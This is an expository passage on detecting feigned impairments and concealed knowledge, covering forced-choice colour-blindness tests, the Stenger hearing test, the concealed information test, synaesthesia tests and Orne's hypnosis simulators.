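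A tester can show coloured rectangles any number of times, but there are a limited number of facts to ask about in a crime. *How to detect concealed crime knowledge in situations with little information* (2022) describes a test that reuses each fact in several different pairs of answers. This test still distinguished people who knew the facts from those who didn't, though less well than an ordinary test.

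Honest people are presumably no better than feigners at inventing random sequences. But the computer in the colour experiment placed the green rectangle at random, which protects honest people with regular habits from looking like feigners, whether the tester counts right answers or switches between right and wrong. Too many switches are therefore the same kind of evidence as a below-chance score.

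When the colours stayed the same throughout, the runs test reached an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for the total score. An AUC of 0.69 means that if we pick one feigner and one simulated guesser at random, the feigner will look more suspicious 69% of the time. This is better than chance, but the AUC would have been about 0.92 if every student had switched at the 60% rate. Many students must therefore have switched less often. The AUC also peaked at 50 to 70 trials and then fell, whereas a steady excess of switches would have kept it rising. The students may have changed their habits as the test went on.

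### Trials that only look harder

Another way to catch people who mix their answers is to vary how difficult the trials look. This method grew out of research on *performance curves*, which show how a person's score changes as a test gets harder. An honest person's curve starts high and gradually falls to chance. Orthey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Frederick and Foster (1991) gave people 100 problems about relationships among abstract figures. People with real cognitive impairment could solve the easiest problems, while everyone had to guess on the hardest. Malingerers scored below chance on the easy problems and moved towards chance as the problems got harder. This makes sense, because someone can deliberately avoid the right answer only when he knows it.

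Hiscock and Hiscock (1989) varied only the apparent difficulty. They showed a patient a five-digit number, then asked him after a wait which of two numbers he had seen. The wait was 5 seconds in the first 24 trials, 10 in the next 24 and 15 in the last. The length of the wait shouldn't have mattered, because even a five-year-old scored above chance at all three lengths. The patient scored at chance in the first block and below chance in the other two, so he seems to have given more wrong answers when he thought the task had become harder.

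Feigners often misjudge how well impaired people do on tests. On the Portland Digit Recognition Test, a forced-choice memory test, people with brain damage get about 78–85% right and malingerers average about 56–76%, according to Suhr and Gunstad in *The Effects of Coaching on the Sensitivity and Specificity of Malingering Measures*.

Orthey and colleagues applied the idea to colour by varying the opacity of the rectangles. At 100% opacity the colours are solid, and at 10% they are nearly transparent but people with normal vision can still see them. Ten trials used solid colours, and the other 90 used every whole percentage from 10 to 99 once, in random order. A student who is mixing right and wrong answers has to decide how well a colour-blind person would see faint and vivid colours. He may think that even a colour-blind person could see the most vivid ones, and pick green more often on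 those trials. If he can't tell the colours apart at all, opacity doesn't affect how often he is right.

For each student, the experimenters calculated the correlation between a trial's opacity and whether the answer was right, which they call the *response bias*. Their measure of suspicion was the correlation's p-value, the probability that guessing would produce a correlation at least that strong.

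| Measure | AUC with the same colours throughout | AUC with varied opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Switches | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Response bias | not applicable | 0.70 |

Ten of the 36 students (27.8%) had a correlation significant at the 5% level, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. With so few students, the true detection rate could be from about 15% to 45%. Six of the ten were right more often when the colours were vivid, and the other four when the colours were faint. A tester who looked for only one of these patterns would have missed the students who showed the other.

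The experimenters scored low totals as suspicious, so the 0.39 for the total score, which is below 0.5, means that the feigners picked green more often than the guessers did. Perhaps some of them gave too many right answers on the vivid trials. The difference may also be due to chance, because the confidence interval (0.28 to 0.51) just includes 0.5.

The runs test did worse when the opacity varied, and its result of 0.58 is not reliably better than chance. Orthey and colleagues suggest that the students paid attention to the opacity instead of to how often they switched. The random order of the trials may also have helped them. A student who picks green when the colours are vivid and red when they are faint will switch whenever the opacity changes. Because the computer varies the opacity at random, his switches will look random too, and only the correlation between his answers and the opacity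 will show that he is following a rule.

### Real colour-blind people

No colour-blind person took the test. The experimenters used simulated guessers instead, arguing that someone with red/green blindness by definition cannot distinguish two colours that differ only in red and green. But the rectangles were the purest red and the purest green that a screen can display, and on an ordinary screen that green is much brighter than that red, so many colour-blind people could probably tell them apart by brightness. Most people with a red/green deficiency can also distinguish strong reds and greens to some extent.

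A real colour-blind person might therefore score far above 50, and the students' scores would then look suspiciously low. The response bias has a more serious problem. Fading both rectangles also shrinks the difference in brightness between them, so an honest colour-blind person who relies on brightness would be right more often when the colours are vivid, as were six of the ten students with a significant bias. Until somebody tries the test on colour-blind people, the 5% false-alarm rate applies only to people who can't tell the rectangles apart in any way. A tester could vary the brightness of each rectangle at random, so that the brighter one is red as often as green, which would make colour-blind people more likely to meet that condition.

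The experiment also relied on the students' own accounts to decide whom to include. People don't always know why they act as they do, but they may be more reliable about what they did, which is what the experimenters asked. In practice, a tester doesn't know in advance which strategy a suspect is using. Among the uncoached students in the apartment experiment, the runs test had an AUC of only 0.26, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Ten of these 25 students had avoided the right answers, and someone who is nearly always wrong hardly ever switches between right and wrong answers. Orthey and colleagues therefore recommend checking the total score first and applying the runs test only to people who pass.

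### Later evidence on switching

No published study seems to have repeated the opacity experiment. More evidence supports the runs test, most of it from tests of hidden knowledge.

The apartment experiment had only 20 questions, so the experimenters had to increase the difference in switching between innocent students and coached liars. They did this by alternating the correct answer between left and right. A student who changes sides from one question to the next then stays correct or stays incorrect, and one who stays on the same side switches between correct and incorrect. The experimenters expected innocent students, who couldn't tell which answer was correct, to change sides often to make their choices look random, which would produce few switches between correct and incorrect answers. They expected coached liars to concentrate on mixing correct and incorrect answers and so produce more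 switches.

The AUC for the coached students was 0.69. When the experimenters checked the total score first and then the number of switches, they caught 11 of the 26 coached liars and wrongly flagged one of the 26 coached innocents. They acknowledge that these figures may be too favourable, because they set the cut-off for switches using the same innocent students.

Alternating the sides also loses the protection of random placement. An innocent person who answers left, right, left, right will get either all 20 questions right or all 20 wrong. If he gets them all wrong, he would seem certain to be lying, because the chance of guessing wrong 20 times in a row on a randomised test is less than one in a million.

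*Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment* (2024) describes a larger experiment, in which 277 students at an Israeli college had to deny that they studied there. An interviewer asked them 46 two-choice questions about the college, such as the name of its president. The researchers flagged the 86 students (31%) who gave 16 or fewer right answers. They then flagged anyone else with fewer than 18 runs or more than 28. The lower limit was meant to catch people who start with many wrong answers and later make up for them with a string of right ones. With both limits, the researchers caught another 28 students, which raised the detection rate to 41%.

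The second check flagged 28 of the 191 students who had passed the first (15%), but about 10% of pure guessers would also fall outside those limits on the number of runs. The experiment had no honest group, so it doesn't show how many innocent people the second check would flag.

It does offer better evidence that liars switch too often. The 53 students with 22 to 24 right answers averaged 25.75 runs, where guessing would produce 23.5. They switched about 55% of the time, so the tendency appeared again, but only half as strongly as the 60% rate implies. At 55%, the average liar would be only one standard deviation above the average guesser, even in a test with 100 trials.

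Time pressure may make liars easier to catch. In *Effects of time pressure on strategy selection and strategy execution*, Orthey, Palena and colleagues (2019) tested 120 people with and without knowledge of a mock crime. Having to answer quickly did not change which strategies people chose, but it made those who wanted their answers to look random worse at achieving this.

### Feigners who ignore the colours

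A lawyer can warn a client about switches as well as wrong answers. Orthey and colleagues accept this, but reply that guarding against several measures at once is mentally taxing. This is plausible for someone who decides on every trial whether to be right or wrong and has to keep track of his total, his switches and the opacity.

He could instead ignore the colours. If the computer places the green rectangle at random, that supplies all the randomness he needs, so he can answer in a memorised pattern, such as left, left, right. If the tester places the rectangles in a predictable order, the feigner can protect himself by using his own random source, such as whether the last digit on a clock is odd or even.

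His total, his switches and his response bias will all look like a guesser's, and no analysis of which answers were right or wrong will help, because his answers no longer depend on the colours. The students in the colour experiment evidently didn't all do this, or the runs test and the response bias would have found nothing. But they had little time to prepare and received five euros or course credit for taking part. A claimant with a large payment at stake could plan his answers in advance, and the tester would have to measure something other than which rectangle he picks to catch him.

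## Hidden hearing and hidden knowledge

Someone faking a deficit can defeat any test that counts right and wrong answers by ignoring the stimuli, but he has to know which ones to ignore. Someone who claims to be deaf in one ear, for example, must respond to tones in his good ear but not to tones in the other. The Stenger test, developed in Germany in the early 1900s, includes trials on which he cannot tell what his good ear is receiving.

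The test relies on the fact that when the same tone reaches both ears at once and is clearly louder in one, the listener hears a single tone on the louder side and does not notice the tone in the other ear. "Louder" here means further above the ear's *threshold*, the faintest level it can detect, so a weak ear needs a stronger tone to reach the same loudness.

### The same tone in both ears

Bell, Westcott and Jedrzejczak (2025), in *A Critique of the Stenger Test*, illustrate the test with a patient whose good ear has a threshold of 0 decibels (dB), which is normal. On an ordinary hearing test, the other ear seems to have a threshold of 60 dB. The tester plays a 20 dB tone to the good ear and the same tone at 40 dB to the other. Suppose one man has this loss and another, with two normal ears, is feigning it.

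| Tones | Man with a real loss | Feigner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB in the good ear | Hears it and responds | Hears it and responds |
| 40 dB in the "deaf" ear | Hears nothing and stays silent | Hears it and stays silent |
| Both at once | Hears the tone in his good ear and responds | Hears a tone only in his "deaf" ear and stays silent |

When both tones play, the feigner's silence gives him away, because by his own account he should have heard the 20 dB tone.

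The test is hard for a feigner to beat even if he knows how it works. A 40 dB tone in his "deaf" ear sounds much the same to him whether or not there is a fainter tone in the other ear, yet to keep up his story he must stay silent when the 40 dB tone is alone and respond when the fainter one is added. If he responds both times, he reveals that he hears 40 dB in the "deaf" ear. A man with a real loss can easily tell the two cases apart, because he hears nothing in the first and a tone in the second. As with the Ishihara plate that colour-deficient people read best, the feigner has to match someone whose disability makes the task easier.

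Arslan, Edizer and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic utility of Stenger test*, gave the test to 474 young men whose ordinary hearing tests showed profound or total deafness in one ear. They compared the results with the auditory brainstem response, the electrical activity that clicks set off in the hearing nerve and brainstem. Electrodes can record it while the patient is sedated, so it doesn't depend on his cooperation. The recordings confirmed the loss in 446 men. The other 28 had exaggerated a real loss of about 30 to 70 dB, claiming 97 to 120 dB.

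The Stenger test was positive for 16 of the 28 exaggerators (57%) and for only two of the 446 others (0.4%). Arslan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 57%, but they treat real deafness as the thing to detect. As a test for feigning, it has a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of more than 99%. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of feigning, but the test misses many exaggerators. An earlier study of 200 people, which they cite, found a similar sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 99.4%.

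The procedure may have helped the 12 men who escaped detection. The tester played a steady, faint tone to the good ear and raised the level in the bad ear by 5 dB at a time. A man who noticed the sound move across his head could work out that the faint tone was still playing and keep pressing the button. Mixing in trials with a tone in the bad ear alone should make this harder.

Bell and colleagues cite other estimates that the test detects 42%, 48% or 100% of false or exaggerated losses. Many of these studies used volunteers with normal hearing who were told to simulate deafness, and real patients may behave differently. The test also works only when the claimed losses in the two ears differ by at least 30 to 40 dB, so it can't detect someone who feigns the same loss in both. In one group of 225 patients with false or exaggerated losses, testers could use it on only 57%, and it correctly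 identified only half.

Clinicians also use the test to estimate how well a feigner really hears. They raise the level in the "deaf" ear until he stops responding, and take that level as a guide to his true threshold. Norrix, Rubiano and Mullera (2017), in *Estimating nonorganic hearing thresholds using binaural auditory stimuli*, tried this on 16 adults with normal hearing who were feigning a loss in one ear. They expect the level to lie between the true threshold and about 17 to 19 dB above it in 90% of cases. They attribute the spread to differences in criterion. A feigner can't prevent the two tones from merging into one, but he does decide how strong the sound on the "deaf" side must be before he goes silent.

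Bell and colleagues want audiologists to give up the test. They suggest that a tone in the bad ear may cause small muscles in both middle ears to contract and muffle the tone in the good ear. The patient would then be silent because he really hears nothing. Bell and colleagues report no experiments of their own. Some recent measurements they cite put the muffling at only 1 or 2 dB, although older ones suggest up to 20 dB.

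Arslan and colleagues' results count against a large muffling effect in people with profound deafness. The tone in the good ear was only 5 dB above threshold, so a little muffling would have made it inaudible, yet 444 of 446 men kept responding as the level in the deaf ear rose. But a loud tone in the deaf ear set off no measurable muscle reflex in nearly all the men tested for one. The muscles may behave differently in people with moderate loss. Researchers could settle this by giving the Stenger test to people whose brainstem responses confirm a moderate loss in one ear.

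Even if the muscles play no part, a positive result shows only that a patient hears more than he reports, not that he is misreporting on purpose. Some patients, many of them children, have a functional hearing loss and believe that they cannot hear. A normal brainstem response doesn't settle the question either, because it shows that a sound has reached the brainstem, but the patient could still be unaware of it.

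### One true detail among several

An examiner can use a *concealed information test*, also called a guilty knowledge test, to test whether a suspect remembers a crime. The examiner asks about a detail that only someone involved should know and presents the true answer among several equally plausible false ones. In an example from Geven (2020), the question is where a victim's body was found, and the options are bathroom, bedroom, kitchen, garden and living room. The suspect usually answers "no" to every option. The examiner ignores these answers and measures the suspect's physical reactions, such as sweating, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity.

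When people notice something new or significant, they sweat slightly more, their breathing becomes shallower and their heart slows. This *orienting response* fades as a stimulus becomes familiar, but stays larger for things that matter to the person, such as his own name. A suspect who knows that the body was in the bedroom should therefore react more to "bedroom" than to the names of other rooms. He doesn't need to feel guilty or afraid, and experimenters have detected knowledge in people who had no reason to hide it and gave no spoken answers.

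If the suspect does not know where the body was, each of the five rooms is equally likely to produce his largest reaction. With six questions like this about different details, the probability that the true answer produces the largest reaction every time is (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. The probability that it does so at least k times is the sum of C(6, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(6−j) from j = k to 6.

| Questions out of six on which the true answer draws the largest reaction | Chance for someone who knows none of the details |
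|---|---|
| At least 3 | 9.9% |
| At least 4 | 1.7% |
| At least 5 | 0.16% |
| All 6 | 0.0064% |

The examiner can choose his false-positive rate in advance, but a stricter rule will miss more people who know the details. Suppose that a guilty suspect has a 70% chance of reacting most to the true answer on each of six questions. Requiring all six matches will detect him only 12% of the time, while requiring four will detect him 74% of the time.

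The American psychologist David Lykken tried the method in 1959 on 49 male students. Thirteen acted out both a murder and a theft, 24 acted out one of the two, and 12 did neither. The "murderer" lost a hand of poker to an assistant, pretended to kill him and hid the weapon in a desk drawer. Another experimenter, who didn't know what each student had done, then asked six questions about each crime while measuring skin conductance. He warned the students that a guilty reaction would bring an electric shock, but the shocks followed a fixed schedule. On some questions, the true answer varied at random from student to student, so the experimenter didn't know which answer was true.

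Lykken gave two points when the true answer produced the largest reaction and one point when it produced the second largest. He counted anyone who scored more than 6 points out of 12 as guilty. This rule correctly classified 44 of the 50 interrogations about a crime the student had committed and all 48 about a crime he had not. One student, who had kept up a false identity under interrogation by the Soviet secret police some years earlier, committed both mock crimes, and the test detected both.

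The perfect record with innocent students was probably partly luck. Lykken thought that about one innocent person in 50 would fail by chance, which fits a rule requiring four or more largest reactions out of six. His actual rule also gave points for second-largest reactions, which raises the chance to about 7.7% with five options, so he could have expected three or four false positives in 48 interrogations.

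### How well it works in the laboratory and in Japan

*The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* (Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, 2003) combined 80 laboratory studies of skin conductance. The average effect size was 1.55, which, like d′, is a distance between averages in standard deviations. Some studies compared people who knew the details with people who didn't, and others compared knowledgeable people's reactions to true and false answers. Studies of mock crimes averaged 2.09. At that effect size, if scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen guilty person would score higher than a randomly chosen innocent one about 93% of the time. The ten studies closest to ideal conditions averaged 3.12. The test worked better when it had at least five questions, when people had to answer "no", and when they had a reason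 to try to beat it.

That last result is unusual when the subject wants to mislead the tester. Someone who tries harder to fake colour blindness is usually harder to catch, but a suspect who is anxious to hide what he knows may react more strongly to it.

Brain recordings give effects of a similar size. The P300 is a rise in voltage that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something relevant to him. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner (2025), in *Decoding deception with the P300*, combined 54 studies and found an average effect size of 1.59. A 2014 meta-analysis led by Ewout Meijer had found 1.89 for the P300, compared with 1.55 for skin conductance, 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. But the P300 did better than skin conductance only when the hidden items were personal details, such as the subject's own name, and not in mock crimes, which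 are closer to what the police need.

Some versions of the test use reaction times, because people take longer to respond to a familiar item when they have to deny knowing it. *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times* (klein Selle, Or and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual explanation, which is a conflict between recognising the item and pressing the button for "unfamiliar". *No evidence for the utility of negative cues* (Kawashima and Kabata, 2026) tested another indirect measure, how much people slow down in a visual search when a cue shows them what to ignore, and found no evidence that it reveals hidden knowledge.

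Japan is the only country where the police use the concealed information test widely. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) describes about 100 examiners who handle some 5,000 cases a year. An examiner usually asks four to seven questions and repeats each one three to five times, changing the order of the options. Before each question, the examiner shows the suspect all the options and asks whether he knows the true one or has any worries about the others. If the suspect says he knows the answer, the examiner skips the question.

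Matsuda and colleagues describe an experiment in which 36 Japanese examiners judged recordings from 152 people without knowing which 80 had committed a mock crime. The examiners called 20.4% of the cases inconclusive. In the rest, they correctly identified 86.4% of the guilty and 94.5% of the innocent. These figures show how well examiners read the recordings, but mock crimes can't show how often real suspects have forgotten a detail of the crime or learned it from the news.

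Evidence from real cases is scarce. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad found only two field studies, and *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012) still reported only two almost a decade later. To measure the test's accuracy, researchers need to know who committed each crime, and confessions are an unreliable way to establish this. Police are more likely to press a suspect until he confesses if he has failed the test. A guilty suspect who passes may never confess, in which case researchers don't count his result as an error.

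### What the inference needs

The argument is the same as with the red and green cards, except that the suspect sweats instead of pointing. Fear alone does not undermine the argument, because a frightened innocent man should react strongly to all five rooms.

With the cards, the tester could decide at random where green would go, but he can't choose where a murderer left a body. He has to find false answers that are as plausible as the true one, as the testers did for the man who claimed amnesia. If most bodies turn up in bedrooms, an innocent suspect may single out "bedroom" too, and the one-in-five figure no longer applies.

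A suspect may also have private reasons to react to one of the options. Matsuda and colleagues give the example of an innocent man who recently bought a watch and then hears "watch" in a list of accessories a thief might have stolen. He may react most to that word every time the question is asked. If the thief did take a watch, repeating the question makes the false result look more reliable.

The statistical test that Matsuda and colleagues recommend would not expose this error. Suppose an examiner presents five options five times each and records 25 reactions. He subtracts the average reaction to the other options from the average reaction to the true answer. A computer then repeats the calculation 1,000 times, each time treating five randomly chosen reactions as the reactions to the true answer. If only ten of the random differences are as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. This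 result shows that the man's reaction to "watch" is unlikely to be a fluke, but it doesn't show why he reacts to it.

Asking about different details protects an innocent man much better than repeating one question. Even if he has a private reason to react to one option in every question, and always does, his chance of matching all six true answers is still 1 in 15,625, provided his reasons have nothing to do with the crime. This may be part of why different questions tend to work better than repeats. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad first found the two equally good, but different questions did better in a later experiment.

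Japanese examiners often have too few secret details for this, so they analyse each question separately. They also use the test to search for facts that the police don't know. If a woman is missing, they may read out a list of cities and see whether the suspect reacts differently to one of them. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) moved a dot across a map. Some of the 81 participants knew where a fictional terrorist attack would take place. As the dot passed the target, these participants' breathing became shallower and their skin conductance rose, while the others showed no such change. In real searches, the true answer is unknown, and a suspect may react to a city because his sister lives there. Japanese police use such results as leads and look for other evidence to support them.

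Leaked details of the crime are the most serious threat to innocent suspects. If a newspaper or an interrogator has mentioned the bedroom, an innocent man will recognise it too. The test will then correctly show that he can tell the true answer from the false ones, but the examiner will be wrong to conclude that he was at the scene. In Japanese trials, lawyers often ask whether the defendant could have learned the detail during questioning, heard it as a rumour or guessed it. Asking a suspect before the test what he knows helps only if he remembers hearing the detail and is willing to say so.

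Guilty people can also fail to react because they never noticed a detail. Many of Lykken's mock murderers said afterwards that they had not seen the map on the wall or the chess set on the bookcase. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, tested 20 people one week after a mock crime and found that skin conductance reacted more to central details than to peripheral ones. The P300 depended less on how thoroughly people had taken in a detail, so it may better detect details they barely noticed.

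Deliberate control is harder to rule out. A suspect may be unable to suppress his reaction to the true answer, but he can try to produce reactions to the false ones. Lykken pointed out that this can backfire. If the true answers consistently produce the *smallest* reactions, that pattern reveals his knowledge, just as a below-chance score would. He also can't feel his skin conductance change, so he has trouble judging how large a reaction he has produced. But if he disturbs the recording without leaving a consistent pattern, the examiner may find nothing.

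Knappe and colleagues found that the size of the P300 effect depends on whether people try such countermeasures. They recommend a version in which the person first confirms having seen an item and then decides whether a second item is a target. This resists countermeasures better but is not immune. Another approach is to show items in such rapid succession that most never reach awareness, though a familiar one tends to be noticed. *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces* (2026) describes earlier work with names in which people could not beat the test by trying not to see the familiar name or by trying to see an unfamiliar one. Researchers have yet to confirm this for faces.

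### Why accusatory questions lack this protection

Most police forces use a different polygraph test, the *control question test*. The examiner compares a suspect's reaction to an accusation, such as "Did you rob the Mart last night?", with his reaction to a broader question, such as "Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?" A larger reaction to the accusation counts as a sign of lying.

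An innocent suspect can tell these two questions apart as easily as a guilty one can. He knows which of them could send him to prison, so he may react more strongly to it. The difference in his reactions shows that he distinguishes the questions, which the examiner already knew. To conclude that he is lying, the examiner has to assume that an innocent person would be at least as troubled by the broader question, and the probability that this is true of a particular suspect can't be calculated. *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* (2019) notes that critics object to the lack of an adequate control and to how many truthful people fail.

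Accusatory questions have the advantage that an examiner can ask them about almost anything. If several armed robbers were in a shop and one of them fired, they may all know the same details, in which case a concealed information test will not identify which of them fired. Meijer and Verschuere (2014) write in *What's on your mind?* that lie detectors suit many situations but produce false positives, while the concealed information test suits fewer but lets the examiner set a very low risk of false accusation in advance.

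### Checking how the response comes about

A suspect's failure to react to a detail suggests ignorance only if that suspect would have reacted had he known it. Matsuda and colleagues say that about 25% of people show no measurable skin response.

Japanese examiners can check directly whether and how a suspect's body reacts to something he recognises. Before asking about the crime, they have him choose a playing card, then record his reactions while they read out several numbers, including the one on the card. They can find out which card he chose, so they know which number he certainly recognises. If that number produces no reaction, a lack of reaction to the crime details means very little. If it does produce one, the suspect may still behave differently once the questions matter to him.

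The Stenger test has no equally direct check. The result is positive when the patient does not respond, but this reveals feigning only if the louder tone has hidden the fainter one without making it impossible to hear on its own. To confirm this in a patient, the tester would have to ask where he heard the tone, and a feigner will not answer honestly. Researchers therefore have to study the effect in people with no reason to mislead them, as Norrix and colleagues did when they asked volunteers to judge where pairs of tones seemed to come from. A clinician who applies the result to a suspected feigner has to assume that the patient's ears work the same way, which Bell and colleagues dispute.

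## Synaesthesia and hypnosis compared with pretence

Some people claim to have an experience that most people lack, and a tester may suspect them of inventing it. In *synaesthesia*, one kind of stimulus automatically triggers a second experience. Someone with the most studied form may always experience red when reading the letter A, even if the ink is black.

An ability is much harder to fake than an inability, but anyone can say that the letter A is red. Testers have therefore looked for something that synaesthetes can do and pretenders can't.

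### Asking for the colours again

In 1987, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested a woman who said that words had colours. They asked her to describe the colour of each item on a long list, and when they repeated the list ten weeks later without warning, she gave the same colours. In 1993 they reported on nine synaesthetes, who matched about 92% of their earlier answers after a year, while people without synaesthesia matched about 38% after a week.

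*How do Different Types of Synesthesia Cluster Together?* (2022) calls this kind of retest the "gold standard". It relies on synaesthetes having fixed colours and everyone else answering more or less at random. But a pretender who has read about synaesthesia will expect the retest. He can memorise a colour for each of the 26 letters, then give every word the colour of its first letter.

In 2007, David Eagleman and colleagues put a quicker version, the Synesthesia Battery, online. *Validating a standardised test battery for synesthesia* (2015) describes how it works. The screen shows each letter three times in random order, and each time the person picks its colour from a palette. This takes about ten minutes. The program records each colour as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, and measures how far apart the three choices for each letter are.

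Suppose someone picks pure red (1, 0, 0) for A, then two slightly more orange reds, (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0). The distances between the three choices add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Red, orange (1, 0.5, 0) and yellow (1, 1, 0) would give 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.0. A person whose average over all the letters is below 1 is classed as a synaesthete. Other people usually score around 2.0, according to *Investigation of the relationship between neuroplasticity and grapheme-color synesthesia* (2024).

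Those other people presumably had no reason to try to pass. A pretender who picks black every time gets a perfect score of 0, and he will pass unless the researcher also checks how many different colours he used. He can pretend more convincingly at home by keeping a list of colours next to his keyboard. Participants in *Is synaesthesia a dominantly female trait?* received a web address and took the test in their own time.

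The battery also includes a speed test, in which people must quickly judge whether the colour of a letter matches the one they chose for it. The 2024 study argues that this rules out memory strategies, because they take time and lead to errors. This is true of a list someone has just learned, but practice can make recall fast, as it does with multiplication tables. The researchers did not apply the test strictly, and kept six participants who scored between about 75% and 85%.

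A retest can also reject honest people. Someone whose A is red one week and brown the next will fail even if both reports are true. Julia Simner argued in *Defining synaesthesia* (2012) that researchers who select participants for their consistency can't treat consistency as a discovery about synaesthesia. Even accepted synaesthetes are much more consistent about some aspects of their colours than others. Rothen and Meier retested 13 synaesthetes after two to three weeks in *Do Synesthetes Have a General Advantage in Visual Search and Episodic Memory?* (2009). Their old and new choices correlated at 0.94 for hue but only 0.58 for brightness, compared with 0.21 and 0.24 for controls. Researchers can reasonably use the test to find people with stable colours, but failing it is weak evidence of lying.

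### A shape made of 2s among 5s

In 2001, Ramachandran and Hubbard published a test in which memorising colours should not help a pretender. They showed people a display of black characters for one second. Some of the characters, such as 2s among 5s, formed a square, rectangle, triangle or diamond, and people had to say which. They chose the characters so that a synaesthete would experience, for example, a red shape among green characters. When characters are actually printed in such colours, the shape stands out immediately. A pretender who has memorised that 2 is red must find the 2s before he can apply that rule, and by then he has already found the shape.

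The two synaesthetes in the experiment were right 81% of the time, and the 40 controls 59%. Guessing would give 25%. If people guessed whenever they missed the shape, the synaesthetes saw it on about 75% of the trials and the controls on about 45%.

Rothen and Meier reviewed later search experiments, including those led by Palmeri, Laeng, Hubbard and Edquist, and then gave the hidden-shape test to 13 synaesthetes.

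| Experiment | Synaesthetes | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Hubbard | 2 | 40 | Synaesthetes more accurate |
| Palmeri and colleagues | 1 | 7 | Synaesthete faster, and less affected by extra digits |
| Laeng and colleagues | 1 | 8 | Extra characters slowed the controls but not the synaesthete |
| Hubbard and colleagues | 6 | Separate controls for each | Five of the six did better than their controls |
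| Edquist and colleagues (2006) | 14 | 14 | No advantage |
| Gheri and colleagues | 7 | 7 | No difference |
| Rothen and Meier | 13 | 13 | No significant difference |

The clearest advantages come from experiments with one or two synaesthetes, who may have been unusual because synaesthetes with particularly strong experiences are more likely to approach researchers. Three of Rothen and Meier's synaesthetes clearly beat their matched controls. Rothen and Meier say that if they had tested only those three, they would have concluded that synaesthesia helps. But one control also clearly beat the synaesthete she was matched with, and they conclude that the test can't be used to diagnose true synaesthesia.

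Their experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage. They estimated the advantage at 0.19 to 0.32 standard deviations, but with 13 people in each group, a real advantage of 0.3 would reach significance only about one time in nine. A larger replication by Ward and colleagues partially supported the original finding, according to *Can grapheme-color synesthesia be induced by hypnosis?*.

Even a reliable advantage might only mean that synaesthetes try harder, since they know that the experiment is about their colours. Gheri and colleagues' experiment could have ruled this out, because synaesthetic colours should have helped participants find the target in one condition and hidden it in the other, whereas extra effort should have helped in both. A pretender could do badly on purpose in the second condition, so an improvement in the first would be stronger evidence. Gheri and colleagues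 found neither effect. However, they had tested the consistency of participants' colours only for letters they heard, and the search used letters they saw.

These failures don't show that synaesthetes make up their colours, because an honest synaesthete may do no better than anyone else. A shape will stand out only if the colours arise before the person attends to each character, and a synaesthete need not claim that they do. Many say they see the colours "in the mind's eye", as all 13 of Rothen and Meier's participants did. Others see the colours out in front of them, but those whom Edquist and colleagues tested did no better. *The role of conceptual knowledge in understanding synaesthesia* notes that synaesthetes can clearly distinguish their colours from the real colours of the print.

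### Naming the ink

A tester can also look for a disadvantage, by printing an A in green for someone who says that A is red and asking her to name the ink colour as fast as she can. If red comes to mind automatically, she should be slower than when the ink is red. This is a version of the *Stroop effect*, the delay in naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in green.

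A pretender who remembers the colours he claimed to see can produce this slowdown by pausing whenever the ink clashes with them. Training can also produce it without deliberate pausing, as Meier and Rothen found in 2009 when they trained people without synaesthesia on pairs of letters and colours.

The trained people still failed a test based on conditioning. The experimenters follow a colour, such as blue, with a startling noise until blue alone makes the person sweat slightly. They then show a black letter that the person says is blue. Rothen and Meier's 13 synaesthetes reacted to such letters, while their controls did not. This reaction is harder to fake than a pause, although a pretender might manage it by thinking of the noise.

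Longer training makes the distinction between synaesthesia and pretence less clear. In *Adults can be trained to acquire synesthetic experiences* (2014), Bor, Rothen and colleagues drilled adults on 13 letter–colour pairs for nine weeks. The trainees then showed behavioural and physiological signs of synaesthesia, and most said they had begun to experience colours when they saw black letters. If they were right, someone who practises long enough to pass every test may no longer be pretending.

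Hypnosis may have a similar effect in some people. *Synaesthesia-type associations and perceptual changes induced by hypnotic suggestion* (2017) reports that hypnotically induced hallucinations can be fully automatic, although the experience differs from that of people born with synaesthesia. But a hypnotised person may also misreport, saying what he thinks the hypnotist wants to hear.

### People told to fake hypnosis

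The American psychiatrist Martin Orne coined the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues from which people infer what an experiment is for and how they should behave in it. These include the instructions, rumours about the study, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne showed how strongly they can affect people by having students watch hypnotised people whose dominant hand went rigid, an effect nobody had seen in hypnosis before. When he later hypnotised the students, their dominant hands tended to go rigid too.

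Orne (1971), in *The simulation of hypnosis*, also describes a woman whom Frank Pattie hypnotised in the 1930s. Hypnotic suggestion seemed to make her blind in one eye, and she passed a series of tests for this blindness. She failed only when Pattie devised a test based on a particularly obscure effect. She then admitted that she had worked out how to pass the others. Orne wanted a method that didn't depend on the luck of finding a test the subject couldn't work out.

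Orne therefore compared hypnotised people with people who were faking hypnosis. He chose pretenders who did not respond to hypnosis, so that they wouldn't become hypnotised by accident. They had to score below 4 on two standard scales of susceptibility and respond very little in two further sessions, in which hypnotists tried everything they could to hypnotise them. The pretenders did not know that Orne was looking for unresponsive people, since knowing this might have stopped them from trying.

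One experimenter then told each pretender to convince a second experimenter, an experienced hypnotist, that he was an excellent subject. The first experimenter gave no hints about how to behave, but said that the hypnotist would stop the session if he noticed the faking, so the pretender could assume he was succeeding as long as the session continued. The hypnotist did not know who was pretending. Afterwards, the first experimenter asked each pretender what he had really felt, and Orne excluded anyone who might have been partly hypnotised.

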